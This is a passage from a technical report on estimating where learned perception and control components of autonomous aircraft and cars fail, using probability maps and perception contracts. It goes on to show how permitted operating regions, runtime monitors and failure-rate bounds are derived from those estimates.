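The three rules did far better on the first two functions but had little advantage over a grid on the third. On the first function, every failure lies in conditions that are extremely rare under the assumed distribution, so the estimate depends mostly on the exact position of one short stretch of boundary, where evenly spread runs place few points. The random methods had only three repetitions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

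They also removed the rules one or two at a time on the two-squares problem. Each version had 90 runs, and they repeated it five times:

| Rules in use | Relative error in failure probability | Share of conditions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.044 | 98.0% |
| Refine the boundary | 0.937 | 96.0% |
| Sample failures | 0.217 | 96.0% |
| Explore and refine | 0.185 | 98.0% |
| Refine and sample | 0.248 | 96.5% |
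| Explore and sample | 0.101 | 97.6% |
| All three | 0.036 | 97.8% |

The estimate from boundary refinement alone was off by 94% of the true value. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration, this rule can concentrate on a single failure region. The experiment shows how badly a map can miss other failure regions when every run goes to a boundary the search has already found.

The problem is hard to see in the classification scores because the two squares fill only about 5% of the space. A map that predicted no failures anywhere would classify about 95% of conditions correctly, and boundary refinement on its own scored 96%.

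The experiment doesn't establish that all three rules are necessary. Exploration alone had an error of 0.044, close to the full method's 0.036, and classified slightly more conditions correctly. With five repetitions and no reported spread, the difference in error could easily be chance. The full method did find many more failures (30% of runs, compared with 4% for exploration alone), which matters to engineers who want examples to fix.

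### What the runway map leaves open

The method draws the boundary where F(x) is 0.5. This suits a detector that always gives the same answer at a given glide slope and distance. Between a point where such a detector passed and one where it failed, F(x) expresses uncertainty about which result it would give, so 0.5 is the natural dividing value.

A contract that requires a satisfaction probability of 0.99 needs a boundary other than 0.5. Suppose the testers also vary the weather, time of day and airport, and average over them at each condition. If the detector misses the runway in 30% of pictures at one condition, that condition violates the contract, but a boundary at 0.5 would mark it as safe and the weighted estimate would count it as having no failures.

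Besides moving the line to F(x) = 0.01, the testers would need a binomial or Bernoulli fit, because the current fit has no noise term and can't represent a condition at which some runs pass and others fail. They would also need a refinement rule suited to the new threshold, because F(1 − F) gives the most weight to conditions where the detector fails about half the time.

Moss and colleagues also include a version for systems with random outcomes, which applies importance weights to the observed results without first dividing the map at 0.5. They tested it on an artificial decision-making agent, with conditions varying along one axis. In the harder case, the agent failed in about 0.04% of 100,000 ordinary runs. It failed in about 9% of the runs that the method chose, and the method's estimate of the overall failure rate varied less than one from ordinary sampling. This tests the overall failure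 rate but not whether the map gives the right satisfaction probability at each condition.

The 5.8 × 10⁻³ figure also depends heavily on the assumed distribution, as Moss and colleagues emphasize. Suppose a detector failed on every approach steeper than 4.26 degrees and on no others. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, its failure rate would be 0.0058. If real glide slopes had a standard deviation of 0.75 degrees, the rate would be 0.046, eight times as high.

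The estimate is a failure rate per picture, not per landing, because each run tests only one of the many pictures an aircraft takes on its approach. If the detector failed only between 2.5 and 2.6 nautical miles, a picture drawn from the assumed distribution would rarely produce a failure, but every landing would include one. Whether this matters depends on how long the rest of the landing system can work without a detection, which the study did not test.

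### The aircraft since 2023

Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of a cargo aircraft's learned components. According to AIN's *Joby Aviation Acquires Autonomous Flight Pioneer Xwing* (2024), Xwing had that year become the first company to formally begin FAA certification of a large uncrewed aircraft system, a converted Cessna Caravan. The electric air taxi developer Joby Aviation then bought Xwing.

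In September 2026, a Caravan with Joby's flight system crossed the United States without control input from the safety pilot, as Szondy (2026) reports in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*. The aircraft flew under an experimental FAA certificate for research and development, according to Clubic's *Un avion autonome réalise le tout premier vol transcontinental presque sans pilote*, and the FAA required a safety pilot on board. That certificate permits test flights but doesn't establish that the system meets the standard for commercial service. The reports of the flight don't mention whether Xwing's certification project continued or whether the mapping method contributed to it.

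Joby says the system has made more than 400 flights, according to AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. Even if 400 flights had all ended in a faultless automatic landing, the zero-failure formula would support an average success rate of only about 99.25% at 95% confidence. That rate would apply only to the mix of approaches the aircraft flew.

### A braking car and a traffic jam

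Driving studies have used similar maps. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car that comes upon slow traffic in a left-hand bend. The car detects the vehicle ahead by radar and brakes, and a run fails if the two collide.

The map has three axes: the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the speed of the vehicle ahead (5 to 20 km/h) and the width of the radar's field of view (10 to 25 degrees). Unlike the two speeds, the field of view is a design choice, so the map could help an engineer choose a sensor. In a bend, a radar with a narrow field of view can miss the vehicle ahead until the car is close to it. In two runs where each vehicle's speed was almost the same in both, the car collided when the field of view was 11.4 degrees and stopped in time when it was 13.3 degrees.

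Batsch and colleagues fitted pass/fail results with a squared exponential kernel, a logistic function and the Laplace approximation. They placed the runs either at random or by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each axis into equal intervals and uses every interval once. They did not use earlier results to choose later runs, although they planned to.

With 100 runs, each map was fitted to 90 and checked against the other ten. The map from the random design classified all ten correctly, and the map from the Latin hypercube classified nine. Ten runs are too few to establish much. At 95% confidence, nine correct out of ten shows only that accuracy is at least about 61%.

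The boundaries on the maps from the two 100-run designs differed by at most 4.5 units, in a distance that combines km/h and degrees. With 1,000 runs, the largest difference was 1.25 units. This is evidence that the boundary becomes more stable as runs are added, but it doesn't show that the boundary is correct, since both maps use the same kernel and could share an error.

The study ignored sensor uncertainty and used the simulator's standard radar model, so it did not test a learned component. Each condition had one outcome, and the maps show the probability that this outcome is a collision. As with the runway detector, this probability is different from the share of collisions in repeated runs.

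Ryu and Wei (2022), in *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method*, used earlier results to place new runs. They fit a support vector machine to find the boundary and a Gaussian process to estimate where there is little evidence. They then placed each new run close to the current boundary, where the outcome was still uncertain. They applied this method to simple artificial problems and to the path-planning software of a self-driving car. In their tests, the classifier was considerably more accurate than one trained on random or Latin hypercube runs. Since both classifiers were of the same kind, the gain came from where they placed the runs.

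### Searching scenarios and detector errors together

A failure on the road happens only when a difficult situation coincides with a component error that affects how the car should respond. Mistaking an animal on the road for a pedestrian, for example, is harmless because the car will still stop. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) introduces MLCSHE, a method that searches for hazardous combinations of situations and component errors.

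The tests used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. Seven parameters described the scenario, including the road's curve, the weather, the time of day and the number of pedestrians. Another 22 described the obstacle detector's output.

The search generated these reports instead of running a detector. For each of up to two obstacles, it chose a label, the detection's start and end times, and the position and size of the box around the obstacle at both times. The software filled in the boxes for the times in between. The rest of Pylot then drove the car as if the reports had come from a real detector.

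MLCSHE is an evolutionary search, which keeps good candidates, combines them and changes them at random. It maintains one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs, which splits a problem with 29 parameters into one with 7 and one with 22. It pairs members of the two populations, simulates each pair, and gives each scenario and output the score of its best pairing.

The score measures closeness to a boundary where 10% of runs are unsafe. For each pair, MLCSHE takes all the simulated pairs within a certain distance, finds the share that were unsafe, and computes a 95% interval from L to U. The score is

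max(|U − 0.1|, |L − 0.1|) / 0.9,

and lower is better. A pair therefore scores well only if the share nearby is close to 10% and there are enough nearby runs to make the interval narrow.

The researchers ran each search ten times, with 1,300 simulations of about five minutes in each run. They compared MLCSHE with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and output together in one population. The table shows the average number of distinct pairs each method found near the boundary. Two pairs count as distinct if they differ by more than 10% of the greatest possible distance.

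| Highest score allowed | Range that the interval must lie in | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.3–12.7% unsafe | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5–14.5% unsafe | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 1–19% unsafe | 0.5 | 67 | 167 |
| 0.20 | 0–28% unsafe | 19 | 94 | 315 |

MLCSHE clearly did better at the two loosest limits. The difference at a limit of 0.05 was not statistically significant, and at 0.03 only the genetic algorithm found any pairs. No method found a pair with a score below 0.01. An interval narrow enough for such a score would take about 4,300 runs near a single pair, more than three times the whole budget.

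So a pair that counts as "near the boundary" at a limit of 0.10 may have an unsafe share anywhere between 1% and 19%. A safety engineer who needs to tell 1% from 5% would learn little from that label. The intervals also assume that the nearby results are independent trials, but the search chose those runs partly based on earlier results. The unsafe share can therefore depend on where the search sampled as well as on how the car behaves.

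Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, presents the same study and explains that it leaves out the detector because retraining a network invalidates the boundary found for it. A record of which errors are dangerous in which scenarios can still apply to the next version, but it may include errors that no real detector would make.

To turn such a record into a map for a particular detector, testers also need to know how often it makes each error. At operating parameters x,

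P(violation | x) = Σ P(violation | x, b) P(b | x),

where the sum covers every possible sequence of detector outputs b. MLCSHE searches for combinations where the first factor is near the threshold. The second factor has to come from tests of the detector under the same conditions. If a dangerous error occurs once in a million approaches, it may not affect the permitted conditions at all.

### What the studies measured

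| Study | System | Parameters | Runs | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues | Learned runway detector | 2 | 999 | Failure rate under an assumed distribution |
| Batsch and colleagues | Radar-based braking | 3 | 100 or 1,000 per map | Errors on held-out runs; agreement between maps |
| Sharifi | Driving system with artificial detector outputs | 29 | 1,300 per search | Number of distinct pairs near the boundary |

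These measures can't be ranked. A map can give a good estimate of the overall failure rate and still be wrong in rare conditions, and a long list of pairs near the boundary may leave whole sections of the boundary unexplored.

None of the three studies estimated how often a learned component succeeds at fixed operating parameters and then checked the estimate with repeated runs. Such a check would be feasible for the runway detector. Testers could choose 20 combinations of glide slope and distance near a boundary where the map's satisfaction probability is 0.99, then simulate each one 299 times with weather, time of day and airport drawn at random. The 5,980 pictures would show whether the map's probabilities are roughly right near that boundary, where accuracy matters most.

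The three studies also relied entirely on simulation. Moss and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of conditions that are safe to fly, testing the detector in them on a real aircraft, and comparing its outputs with the simulated ones. Batsch and colleagues write that physical tests are needed before anyone can treat the simulated boundary as the car's real one.

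## From the map to a permitted operating region

A driver, or the software that switches the component on and off, needs a rule for when to use it. Deriving that rule from the map takes several steps, and most of them exclude conditions in which the component would have worked.

### Accepting, rejecting and testing further

Suppose the testers of the braking car have made many more runs (the numbers are again invented). At 46 km/h the estimated mean margin is 1.645 m, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.95. This estimate falls by 0.125 m for every extra km/h, and its standard deviation is 0.3 m at all nearby speeds.

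The best estimate would put the limit at 46 km/h, but there is an even chance that the true mean margin at that speed is too small. The testers therefore accept a speed only if the lower confidence bound clears the threshold. At 42 km/h the mean is 2.145 m, and its one-sided 95% lower bound is 2.145 − 1.645 × 0.3 = 1.65 m, which just clears it. From 43 to 49 km/h the lower bound is too low but the upper bound is not, so those speeds remain undecided. From 50 km/h upwards the upper bound is also too low, so the testers reject those speeds.

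The testers can exclude the undecided speeds or make more runs there. If the estimated means stayed the same, accepting 42 km/h would take evidence equivalent to about 11 runs at that speed. Accepting 44 km/h would take about 43, and 45 km/h about 173, because halving the distance to the boundary takes four times as many runs. Raising the limit from 42 to 44 km/h probably justifies about 30 more runs, but going on to 45 km/h would take another 130. The new runs may also lower the estimate, and then the limit would stay where it is or fall.

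Checking one speed at a time is enough here if the satisfaction probability never rises with speed, because every speed below 42 km/h is then at least as good as 42 km/h. With two or more axes, the testers need the joint calculation for a conservative estimate, so that the 95% covers the whole region.

### Allowing for measurement error

The speed limit has to allow for error in the car's speed sensor. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the speed limit won't exceed the limit. Similarly, if the braking car's speed sensor is off by at most 2 km/h, a limit of 42 km/h on the map becomes a limit of 40 km/h on the sensor's reading.

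With several axes, let R be the accepted region and z the measured conditions. The component may operate at

{z : z + e is in R for every possible measurement error e}.

Errors on different axes add up when the boundary slopes. Suppose that at dusk the accepted speed falls by 1 km/h for every 100 lux of lost light, and the light sensor can be off by 200 lux. The car then has to stay 4 km/h below the limit on the map, 2 km/h for the light sensor's error and 2 km/h for the speed sensor's.

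Many sensors have no strict maximum error. If the speed error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, a car whose sensor reads a steady 40 km/h is above 42 km/h about 2.3% of the time. Increasing the allowance from 2 to 3 km/h would reduce that to 0.13%. Delay also matters, since a car that accelerates at 1 m/s² gains 1.8 km/h in half a second.

None of these allowances covers errors in the simulator. If track tests show that real margins are shorter than simulated ones, the testers should correct the map before they shrink the region.

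### Turning the region into a rule

Suppose the testers have mapped light level too. After shrinking, the limits are 40 km/h in full daylight, 37 under cloud, 33 in the late afternoon and 24 at dusk. The map starts at 20 km/h, so the region contains 58 combinations of a whole-number speed and a light band. A simpler rule keeps fewer of them:

| Rule | Combinations kept | Combinations lost |
|---|---|---|
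| Exact limits: 40, 37, 33 and 24 km/h | 58 | 0 |
| Rounded limits: 40, 35, 30 and 20 km/h | 49 | 9 (16%) |
| 37 km/h in daylight or under cloud, otherwise 24 km/h | 46 | 12 (21%) |
| 33 km/h, and no use at dusk | 42 | 16 (28%) |
| 24 km/h at all times | 20 | 38 (66%) |

Software can apply the exact limits, while a driver may remember only one number. The count treats all combinations as equally useful, so testers should also weight each combination by how often it occurs. For example, a ban at dusk doesn't affect a delivery van that finishes work before then.

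A simplified rule may drop accepted conditions but must never add others. This rules out some obvious shapes. As Christensen and colleagues point out, the convex hull of the good conditions (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all) can enclose bad ones. They instead place a bell-shaped function on every recorded good condition, equal to 1 at that condition and falling towards 0 with distance. If these functions have the values α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on at a condition x, the combined score is

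α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…

and x belongs to the region if the score reaches a threshold. Two good conditions that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 0.84. If a known bad condition scores too high, the method repeatedly narrows the function that contributes most. The same data always produce the same region, whatever order they arrive in, which is useful for certification.

The score measures how close a condition is to good conditions, not how likely the component is to meet its contract there. Testers who build such a region from the conditions their map accepts still have to compare the region with the map, because an undecided condition between two accepted ones can get a high score.

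Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to turn simulation results for their self-parking car into if-then rules, which people can read and check for errors. Two of the published rules cover the same ranges of light, fog and sun angle. One excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls per hour, so they contradict each other at 60 km/h in dry weather. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as the paper's list of units states, two other rules permit fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is below 2,615 metres but forbid it when visibility is better.

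An ordinary decision tree is also trained to make few errors overall, so it may permit some bad conditions to keep many good ones. Testers should mark a branch as permitted only if the map accepts every condition in it. They should then check that no two rules conflict and that no rule becomes more permissive as the weather gets worse.

### Leaving the region

The rule also has to specify what the vehicle does when it leaves the region. It must reach a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. For a car this may mean stopping at the roadside, but sometimes slowing down is enough. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines an operational design domain as a set of pairs, each consisting of a context and the level of service the system provides in it. In one of its examples, a network supports ten packets per second up to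 a given level of interference. For the braking car the pairs are light levels and speeds, so at dusk the car can stay inside the region by slowing to 24 km/h.

The car has to start slowing down early enough to stay within the permitted region. If it enters an unlit tunnel at 40 km/h, it leaves the region at once. To slow to 24 km/h by the entrance with gentle braking of 1 m/s², it has to start braking about 40 metres before the tunnel. A light sensor on the car can't give that much warning, so the car would need a road map with tunnels marked on it.

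The fallback must also work outside the region. If the car relies on the same camera to find a place to stop, the fallback may fail for the same reason as the component. If the light hovers around a limit, the system could switch on and off every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by requiring clearly better light to switch the system on than to keep it running.

### Monitoring the region in service

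A monitor is software that checks during operation whether the vehicle is still inside the region. If the vehicle can measure every axis, the monitor only has to compare the readings with the rule. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (2026), which proposes a safety design for agents built on language models, requires identical readings to produce identical verdicts. Its theory would also permit random verdicts, so the paper presents this requirement as an engineering choice that makes decisions easier to audit.

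Some conditions are hard or expensive to measure on the road. In 2022, Torfah and colleagues proposed learning a monitor from what the vehicle can observe. Cluitmans's *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025) restates their definitions and tests a variation of the method.

The definition of the domain starts with a list of observations that a real vehicle could make. A simulator provides the exact positions of both cars, for example, but the monitor isn't allowed to use them. The definition also needs a prediction horizon of d time steps. A sequence of observations belongs to the domain if every run that could have produced it would still meet the requirement after any further d steps. The monitor reads the last few observations and either raises an alarm or doesn't.

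To train the monitor, the method simulates many runs and fits a classifier that predicts violations d steps ahead. It then adds the cases the classifier gets wrong to the training data and fits the classifier again. These cases are either missed violations or false alarms, and the monitor should err toward false alarms because a missed violation can end in a crash.

Cluitmans tried this with decision trees in three simulated scenarios, in which a car had to avoid a parked one and braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, the car had very few collisions and the alarm rate was stable. As the scenarios became more complex, the trees overfitted their training data and raised far more alarms than the collision rate justified. Testers need to measure both collisions and alarms, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would prevent every collision but keep the car from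 driving at all.

A correct alarm can also come too late. A car braking at 7 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds to stop from 40 km/h, so a one-second horizon is too short.

The definition is too strict for a component that sometimes fails by chance. If a detector misses one vehicle in a thousand in perfect conditions, some continuation always leads to a violation, so the domain is empty. With the map, testers can instead label each simulated sequence by whether the vehicle will be inside the accepted region d steps later, and train the monitor to predict that label. The definition of the region then includes the permitted failure rate, so the monitor doesn't have to predict individual failures.

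A monitor that checks operating conditions doesn't detect errors the component makes inside the permitted region. Cheng (2023) lists ways to catch these errors, including redundancy, checks against physical laws, comparison of results over time, and monitoring how the network reaches its decision. If a detector places a vehicle 30 metres ahead in one image and 80 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, at least one of the distances must be wrong.

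Measuring how well the component is doing overall is harder, because nobody supplies the correct answers during operation. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for components whose environment changes after deployment. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine measured conditions with the uncertainty from the model and its data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The network gives a running estimate of how likely the component is to behave correctly. A region monitor avoids the problem because it needs only the operating conditions, but it won't detect a scratched lens unless the state of the lens is one of the map's axes.

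### How often the component may fail inside the region

The permitted region becomes the assumption of the component's contract. For the braking car, the contract is that if speed and light are inside the region, then with probability at least p* the car stops before touching the obstacle. Outside the region, the contract guarantees nothing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* applies the same principle to a whole system, where leaving the operational design domain voids every guarantee that depends on it. The domain can exclude conditions the machine could physically handle. In the paper's example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it at certain hours.

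No monitor is perfect, so the component will sometimes operate outside the region. Let q be the fraction of uses in which this happens undetected. Inside the region the component fails in at most 1 − p* of uses. Outside it, the worst case is that it always fails. Together these give

P(failure per use) ≤ (1 − p*)(1 − q) + q.

With p* = 0.99 and q = 0.5%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.995 + 0.005 = 0.015, or about 1.5%. Other values give these limits:

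| Threshold p* | q = 0 | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% | q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

If the monitor misses exits in 2% of uses, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the limit only from 3.0% to 2.1%, although the higher threshold takes about ten times as many runs to establish. Improving the monitor would help more. The worst case is realistic for a car in dense fog but very pessimistic for one that is 1 km/h too fast.

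To estimate q, testers need to know how often the vehicle meets conditions outside the region and how often the monitor misses them. If 5% of approaches are outside the region and the monitor misses a tenth of those, q is about 0.5%. If the monitor is tested on 29 exits from the region and misses none, the zero-failure formula gives a miss rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence. Those 29 cases have to be a random sample of the exits that occur in service, since a monitor that always detects fog may still miss slight speeding.

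The bound also depends on the map. If the satisfaction probability is at least p* at every condition in the region, the bound holds for any mix of conditions the car meets there. If only the region's average reaches p*, the bound holds for the mix the testers sampled but may fail for another. Variation that the map averages over, such as the share of wet roads, must have the same distribution in service as in the simulator, and the simulator must be accurate enough near the boundary. One use must correspond to one run, so a per-picture failure rate like the runway detector's doesn't qualify. If the region rests on a 95% claim, the 1.5% figure depends on that claim too.

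### Deriving a region from perception errors

Testers can also find a permitted region without estimating satisfaction probabilities. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, by Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, introduced the perception contract, which describes the perception errors that a controller can tolerate. *Refining Perception Contracts* uses such contracts in its algorithm, DaRePC (Data and Requirement Guided Perception Contract), to work out the light and weather in which a camera-guided aircraft can land.

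Let s be the true state of the aircraft, such as its position and direction, and e the environment, such as the light. The perception system returns an estimate h(s, e). A perception contract M gives a set M(s) of allowed estimates for each true state, here a ball with a centre and a radius that depend on s. The contract must have two properties:

- Conformance: h(s, e) is in M(s) for every state and environment under consideration.
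- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimates from M(s), the aircraft still meets its requirement.

If both hold, the real system meets its requirement. DaRePC looks for such a contract as follows:

1. Sample states and environments, and record the estimates. Fit the centre of M(s) by regression, then choose the radius so that a set share of the estimates lies inside the ball.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach if all its estimates stayed within the contract.
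3. If the reachable states always meet the requirement, stop and accept the environments. If at some moment none of them does, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If only some of them break the requirement, split the starting positions into two smaller groups, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to step 1.

Each removal keeps a nominal environment in which at least one starting position is known to be safe. The study proves that the algorithm always finishes if the contract approaches the perception system's actual estimates as the set of environments shrinks towards the nominal one. The proof also assumes that the system meets or violates its requirement by some margin.

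### Landing in different light

The first case study simulates an aircraft that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends on a 3-degree slope. A neural network finds points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway, or abandon the approach.

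The environment has two parameters. The ambient light intensity ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, with a nominal value of 1.0, and the sun angle ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees), with a nominal value of 0. The researchers wanted at least 90% conformance, with an allowance of one percentage point for sampling error, at 99.9% confidence. The bound from the start of this report gives 34,539 samples, and they used about 40,000.

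After 12 refinements, DaRePC found a contract and a set of environments for which all the computed reachable states met the requirement. In the samples, 92.4% of the estimates conformed to the contract. The set excluded much of the region with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. More surprisingly, it also excluded a region close to the nominal light, between 0.95 and 1.1, where the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the sun made up for the dim light and the system worked reliably. A separate limit on each parameter would either include the glare or exclude many good conditions around it.

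The researchers then simulated complete landings. All 30 landings inside the region met the requirement, while eight of ten outside it did not. They also widened the range of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that set of positions and environments broke the requirement.

### Racing a drone through fog

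In the second case study, a drone flies through a series of gates in a simulator built from photographs of a laboratory. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses and keeps those that match the camera image. The filter also uses past images, so the researchers took their samples along the planned path, where the drone would build up a similar history of images. Conditions ranged from clear air to heavy fog and from bright light to darkness.

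The perception system was very sensitive to these changes, and the researchers aimed for only 70% conformance, using 5,756 samples. DaRePC reached 72.4% after 23 refinements. The accepted environments formed a roughly round region near clear air and bright light. All 20 test flights inside this region met the requirement, while 19 of the 20 flights outside it did not.

### What the two case studies establish

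The 92.4% is an average over the sampled states and environments, so it can hide conditions where conformance is low. The researchers also plot conformance for each part of the landing region, which would help testers find these conditions. They warn that the result depends on the sampling distribution staying the same in service. The sampling bound applies to a contract fixed in advance, but DaRePC fits each contract to the same samples it then uses to measure conformance, so fresh samples would give a sounder figure.

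The proof of safety covers only flights in which every estimate conforms. The 30 landings inside the region produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% conformed. That leaves roughly 14 nonconforming estimates per landing, so the proof probably covers few complete landings, if any. One landing left the computed set of reachable states but still met the requirement. In simulation, the controller evidently tolerates some bad estimates, but the proof does not establish this.

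Thirty successes in 30 landings show only that the success rate is at least about 0.90, at 95% confidence, and 20 in 20 flights show that it is at least 0.86. Both figures are averages over the environments the researchers sampled. The tests outside the regions show that the excluded conditions are mostly bad, but with only ten landings, the true share that break the requirement could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The landing region may therefore leave out many usable conditions.

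Its assumptions would also be hard to monitor. The accepted landings start within a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, at a speed between 9.99 and 10.01 m/s. If engineers shrank that speed range to allow for the error of an ordinary speed sensor, nothing would be left. The light intensity is a simulator setting with no physical unit, so engineers would first have to relate it to something an aircraft can measure.

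Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later addressed some of these limits in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. They use a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path, instead of computing reachable states from a small starting box. If this number falls everywhere outside a target zone, the aircraft will end up in that zone, which keeps it within 3.6 metres of the path. Their algorithm divides the possible states into small cells, computes an upper limit on the function's rate of change in each, and removes environments until that limit is negative everywhere outside the zone. They found suitable environments with simulated images and with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare, altered to show different levels of light and snow. Conformance is still an average in this version.

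In flight, the aircraft knows its estimated position but not its true one, so the contract has to be inverted to bound the true position given the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. A controller can then choose an action that is safe for every position in the set.

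### Choosing between the two routes

| | Probability map | DaRePC |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Complete runs | Mostly single images |
| Knowledge needed | How to run the system | The vehicle's equations of motion and its controller |
| Result | A success probability at each condition | A set of conditions and starting positions |
| Main assumption | The kernel suits the component | Estimates conform to the contract |
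| Occasional large perception errors | Lower the success probability | Fall outside the proof |

Simulating a single image takes much less computation than simulating a complete landing, and DaRePC shows how perception errors lead to an unsafe path. Engineers can map a component that they can't model, and the map gives the probability that the failure bound requires, which DaRePC doesn't provide. If that probability has to come from the 30 successful landings, p* is about 0.905, and with q = 0.5% the component could fail in up to 10% of uses.

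A team that knows the aircraft's equations of motion could use both, first running DaRePC on single images to discard bad light conditions, then mapping complete landings in the rest. If 299 fresh landings from the final region all succeeded, they would support an average success rate of 0.99 and lower the limit from 10% to 1.5%, for the mix of conditions in those landings.
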